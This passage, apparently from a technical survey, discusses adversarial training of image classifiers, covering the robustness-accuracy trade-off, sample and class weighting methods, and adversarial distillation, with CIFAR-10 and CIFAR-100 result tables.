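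They also prove that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every alteration smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. A natural sample is at least $2r$ from every other class, so an alteration smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others.

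This is good evidence against strip-like overlap in the benchmarks, but weak evidence that training can find such a classifier. The proof uses every possible member of each class, not 50,000 examples. Randomly labeled photographs would also be far apart, except for near-duplicates, but a classifier trained on them could predict the labels of new images no better than chance. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice partly to poor generalization. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved both the natural and the robust test accuracy of TRADES. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) instead concludes that the trade-off is inherent in the input space.

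Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how limited data can make robustness and accuracy conflict even when a perfect predictor exists. Suppose a linear model has two weights whose true values are 1 and 0, and the natural training samples contain no information about either. A method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. If we add an altered sample with features (1, 1) and its correct target, 1, the smallest weights that fit become 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight halves, but the second weight, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.5. If the first feature has a variance of 1 among test samples and the second a variance of 9, adding this correctly labeled sample raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2.5.

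This effect disappears when there is enough data to determine every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in natural error between adversarial training and training without attacks shrank as the training set grew. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved natural accuracy when data were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. Neither trend can be safely extrapolated to unlimited data.

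Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, in which a network trained without attacks labels extra images for adversarial training. It improved both natural and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training for every size of labeled set they tried. The top network on RobustBench, which had far more training images, comes within about a percentage point of the natural accuracy of a smaller network trained without attacks. For CIFAR-10, most of the drop in natural accuracy seems to come from limited data and imperfect methods. Some of it may be unavoidable, because some image changes within the usual limit confuse people too.

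Conflicting gradients may also worsen the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2025) finds that the gradient of a term that keeps the network's outputs stable under attack can conflict with the gradient of the classification loss. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict between the natural and adversarial losses, and argues that a weighted average of the two therefore gives a poor trade-off.

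### How much natural accuracy the methods give up

Researchers usually compare sample-weighting methods on the same 50,000 images, where the cost is plain whatever its cause. Wang and colleagues measured it for several methods on CIFAR-10, including friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops attacks early:

| Training method | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-32-10, natural | WideResNet-32-10, AutoAttack |
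|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.86 | 44.90 | 87.80 | 48.46 |
| FAT | 87.97 | 43.90 | 89.70 | 47.48 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 33.35 | 86.30 | 40.30 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 44.22 | 84.83 | 47.10 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 48.10 | 86.36 | 53.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 50.60 | 84.00 | 53.90 |

GAIRAT and MAIL-AT lose both natural accuracy and robustness under AutoAttack. FAT gains 3.1 points of natural accuracy on the ResNet-18 but loses 1.0 point under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES gains robustness but loses natural accuracy, and the tradeoff is worse on the large network. It gains 2.5 points of robustness and loses 2.2 points of natural accuracy on the small network, but gains only 0.5 points and loses 2.4 on the large one.

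The small network may lose more natural accuracy than the table suggests. Another table by Wang and colleagues lists MAIL-TRADES with the same AutoAttack accuracy but a natural accuracy of 80.49%, which would make the loss 3.5 points. Basing the weights on the natural margin instead of the adversarial one reduced the loss, with 82.71% natural accuracy and 49.52% under AutoAttack.

Raising the coefficient in TRADES also increases robustness and lowers natural accuracy, so it is the obvious alternative to weighting. In the experiments of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, raising it from 2 to 4 lowered natural accuracy by 2.3 points and increased accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.0. MAIL-TRADES gained only 1.0 point under PGD-100, with a similar loss of natural accuracy. The training setups differ, and MAIL-TRADES does better under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a fair comparison would need AutoAttack results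 for TRADES at several coefficients.

Some papers summarize the trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness in a single score. *Robust Alignment* ranks methods on CIFAR-100 by the mean of natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which gives GAIRAT 37.99 and MAIL 41.59. This mean overrates networks with little robustness. A ResNet-18 that Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained without attacks has 75.17% natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 and no robustness, yet it would score 37.6, almost the same as GAIRAT. In another comparison, *Robust Alignment* also reports a harmonic mean, which would be zero for such a network.

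### Which samples matter for accuracy and which for robustness

*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, by Ge and colleagues, ranks training images by the probability the network assigns to the true class when given their adversarial counterparts, averaged over the epochs so far. They call the lowest 30% "accuracy-crucial" and the highest 30% "robustness-crucial". They then trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which normally gives the classification loss a coefficient of 1 and the within-pair term a coefficient of 6. From epoch 50, they changed one of these coefficients for one group at a time.

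| Change | On accuracy-crucial images | On robustness-crucial images |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger classification loss (1.5) | Higher natural accuracy, severe robust overfitting | Little effect |
| Weaker classification loss (0.5) | Large drop in natural accuracy, less robust overfitting | Little effect |
| Weaker within-pair term (4, or 1 for the second group) | More natural accuracy for less robustness lost | A worse exchange |
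| Stronger within-pair term (8, or 18 for the second group) | A worse exchange | More robustness for less natural accuracy lost |

Ge and colleagues therefore recommend a weak within-pair term for the hardest images and a strong one for the easiest, the reverse of what GAIRAT and MAIL do. When they raised the term's coefficient steadily with an image's rank, from hardest to easiest, they got a better combination of natural accuracy and PGD-20 accuracy than TRADES did with any fixed coefficient they tried. They also applied the idea to the attack step size in GradAlign, a one-step method. Natural accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.50%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.41% to 40.58%.

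The division between the two groups partly reflects how much room there was to improve. Across the seven methods that Ge and colleagues compared, robust accuracy on the hardest test images was always around 15%, and natural accuracy on the easiest was always around 95%. Nearly all the difference between methods therefore had to be in natural accuracy on hard images and robust accuracy on easy ones.

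The recommendation also seems to contradict ARoW, but the coefficient experiments and ARoW's results both fit a rule that favors images of middling difficulty over the hardest ones. ARoW improved both accuracies by strengthening the within-pair term where the attack succeeds, and its largest gains were on images where the network kept a true-class probability of 0.3 to 0.7 under attack. The coefficient experiments don't rule out such gains, because they leave out the middle 40% of images.

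*Robust Alignment* supports this with different evidence. It defines boundary samples as those the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening the training attack on these samples to 0.8/255, or skipping it, changed natural accuracy but left robust accuracy almost unchanged, probably because the network would seldom withstand a full attack on them anyway. The paper extends its conclusion to sample weights, although its experiments varied only the strength of the attack. If this extension holds, much of the weight that GAIRAT assigns does not improve robustness.

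RAAT, the method built on this finding, uses a weak attack on boundary samples and adds a consistency term. This term blends the adversarial versions of two randomly modified copies of an image and trains the network to give the blend a prediction midway between those for the two unattacked copies. On a ResNet-18, RAAT raised natural accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Cons-AT, an earlier consistency method that doesn't treat boundary samples differently, reached 83.42% and 47.72%, so most of RAAT's improvement may come from the consistency term. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger baseline, raised natural accuracy by 0.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points.

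*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* disputes the view that networks learn hard samples too little. It proposes that a network's internal response should change smoothly as an attack alters the image.

### Sample weights in adversarial distillation

In adversarial distillation, a small "student" network learns from the predicted probabilities of a larger, robust "teacher". Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. A ResNet-18 student scored 44.07% under AutoAttack when its teacher scored 73.71%, but 52.21% when its teacher scored 56.94%.

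The stronger teacher's predictions are overconfident. Attacks designed to fool the student barely change them, so the teacher supplies targets close to one-hot labels, and the student overfits to these targets. Lee and Chung call a sample transferable if an attack on the student changes the teacher's prediction in much the same way as an attack on the teacher would. Only 20% of training samples were transferable with the stronger teacher, compared with 98% with the weaker one.

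Their method, SAAD, weights each sample by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's adversarial counterpart:

$$w = -\sum_k p_k^{\text{teacher}}(x') \log p_k^{\text{teacher}}(x')$$

If the teacher splits its probability 0.60 to 0.40 between two classes, the weight is 0.67. If the split is 0.99 to 0.01, the weight is 0.06, about a twelfth as much. SAAD therefore gives more weight to samples that are hard for both networks. An image that the student misclassifies gets little weight if the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, however vulnerable the student is.

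Those low-weight images can still teach the student to classify unaltered ones. A second version, SAAD-C, adds a loss that matches the student's prediction on each natural sample to the teacher's, with more weight where SAAD gives less:

| Student and teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | SAAD, natural | SAAD, AutoAttack | SAAD-C, natural | SAAD-C, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 73.71% | 84.27 | 50.34 | 85.54 | 50.14 |
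| ResNet-18, 63.38% | 83.69 | 50.35 | 86.39 | 49.72 |
| MobileNetV2, 73.71% | 82.04 | 49.88 | 85.16 | 49.34 |

The student recovers 1.3 to 3.1 points of natural accuracy and loses 0.2 to 0.6 points of robustness. This is a much better trade-off than FAT's, and it suggests that samples with little value for robustness should keep their natural loss. When Lee and Chung dropped these samples and used only the 4,839 transferable ones out of 50,000, natural accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%, and robustness also fell slightly.

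SAAD's lead over other methods is less certain. Lee and Chung report 40.85% accuracy under AutoAttack for ordinary adversarial training, well below other groups' results. Their baselines therefore probably suffer from robust overfitting, which early stopping would reduce. With a teacher whose attacks transfer well, SAAD beat the best earlier distillation method by only 0.14 points.

### Why hard classes get more weight

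Attacks easily confuse some classes, such as cats and dogs, so these classes contain more vulnerable samples. A rule that favors vulnerable samples also favors these classes, even though it doesn't use the class label. Zhao, Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with ordinary adversarial training, correctly classified 49.34% of all test images under PGD, but only 21.00% of those in the weakest class. Suppose a rule gives a weight of 1 to samples the model misclassifies under PGD and 0.1 to the rest, and that training images follow the same proportions. The average weight is then 0.56 over all classes and 0.81 for the weakest class, about 46% higher.

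Giving a class more weight does not guarantee that it becomes more robust. Sample weighting favors the hardest images in the class, which may be atypical or mislabeled, while class weighting also increases the weight of typical images. If cats and dogs both gain weight, the increases may push the boundary between them in opposite directions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues did not include GAIRAT or MAIL in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether sample weights help or harm the weakest class.

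### What protecting weak classes costs

Several methods set weights by class on purpose. Fair robust learning (FRL), by Xu and colleagues, adjusts both the loss weight and the perturbation limit of each class according to its accuracy. DAFA does the same but shifts robustness between similar classes. WAT concentrates training on the worst class, and BAT reweights to even out differences in how easily attacks leave or reach each class. CFA, applied here to TRADES, tunes the attack settings for each class. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested them all with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with RSLAD, an ordinary distillation method, and their own extension of it, ABSLD:

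| Training method | Natural, average | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.03 | 46.44 | 16.80 |
| TRADES | 81.45 | 48.17 | 25.90 |
| FRL | 82.29 | 46.54 | 28.10 |
| DAFA | 82.12 | 48.05 | 29.00 |
| WAT | 81.07 | 45.97 | 29.50 |
| BAT | 86.72 | 48.18 | 20.70 |
| CFA | 78.64 | 50.37 | 26.70 |
| RSLAD | 82.94 | 51.25 | 25.50 |
| ABSLD | 83.04 | 50.25 | 31.00 |

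The measured loss in average robustness depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, WAT raises robustness for the weakest class by 12.7 points and lowers average robustness by 0.5. But TRADES, which treats all classes alike, already provides 9.1 of those 12.7 points. Compared with TRADES, WAT raises weakest-class robustness by 3.6 points and lowers the average by 2.2, while DAFA raises it by 3.1 and lowers the average by 0.1. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD raises weakest-class robustness by 5.5 points and lowers the average by 1.0.

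Small differences in the last column, such as ABSLD's lead over WAT and DAFA, could be due to chance. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of images alone. The weakest class's accuracy also swings during training, so the result depends on the checkpoint. Zhao, Chen and colleagues chose the one with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness.

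With 100 classes, protecting the weakest ones lowers average accuracy more and helps them less. On CIFAR-100, WAT's average accuracy under AutoAttack is 17.52%, compared with 23.55% for TRADES, while accuracy on the ten weakest classes rises only from 3.20% to 3.80%. ABSLD raises accuracy on those classes from RSLAD's 3.70% to 5.60% but lowers average accuracy by 1.1 points. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) also cites a study in which adaptive class weights lowered overall performance.

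ABSLD changes the training targets instead of the weights. It divides the teacher's logits by a temperature before the softmax, and lowers the temperature for classes on which the student's adversarial loss is above average. If the teacher's logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.40 at 5. Hard classes therefore get sharper targets, which push the student harder. In a simpler experiment without a teacher, Zhao, Chen and colleagues first set the true class's target to 0.80 for all classes, then to 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. For the two hardest classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average rose slightly, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

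ABSLD gives hard classes sharper targets, whereas difficulty proportional label smoothing improved average robustness by giving hard images softer ones. These approaches can both help because a hard class, such as cats, also contains many typical images with correct labels, and sharper targets can help the network with these. Sharper targets for an odd or mislabeled cat image could still encourage memorization. ABSLD limits this risk because its targets start from the teacher's prediction for each image, so a cat image that the teacher classifies with less confidence keeps a softer target than a typical one at the same temperature.
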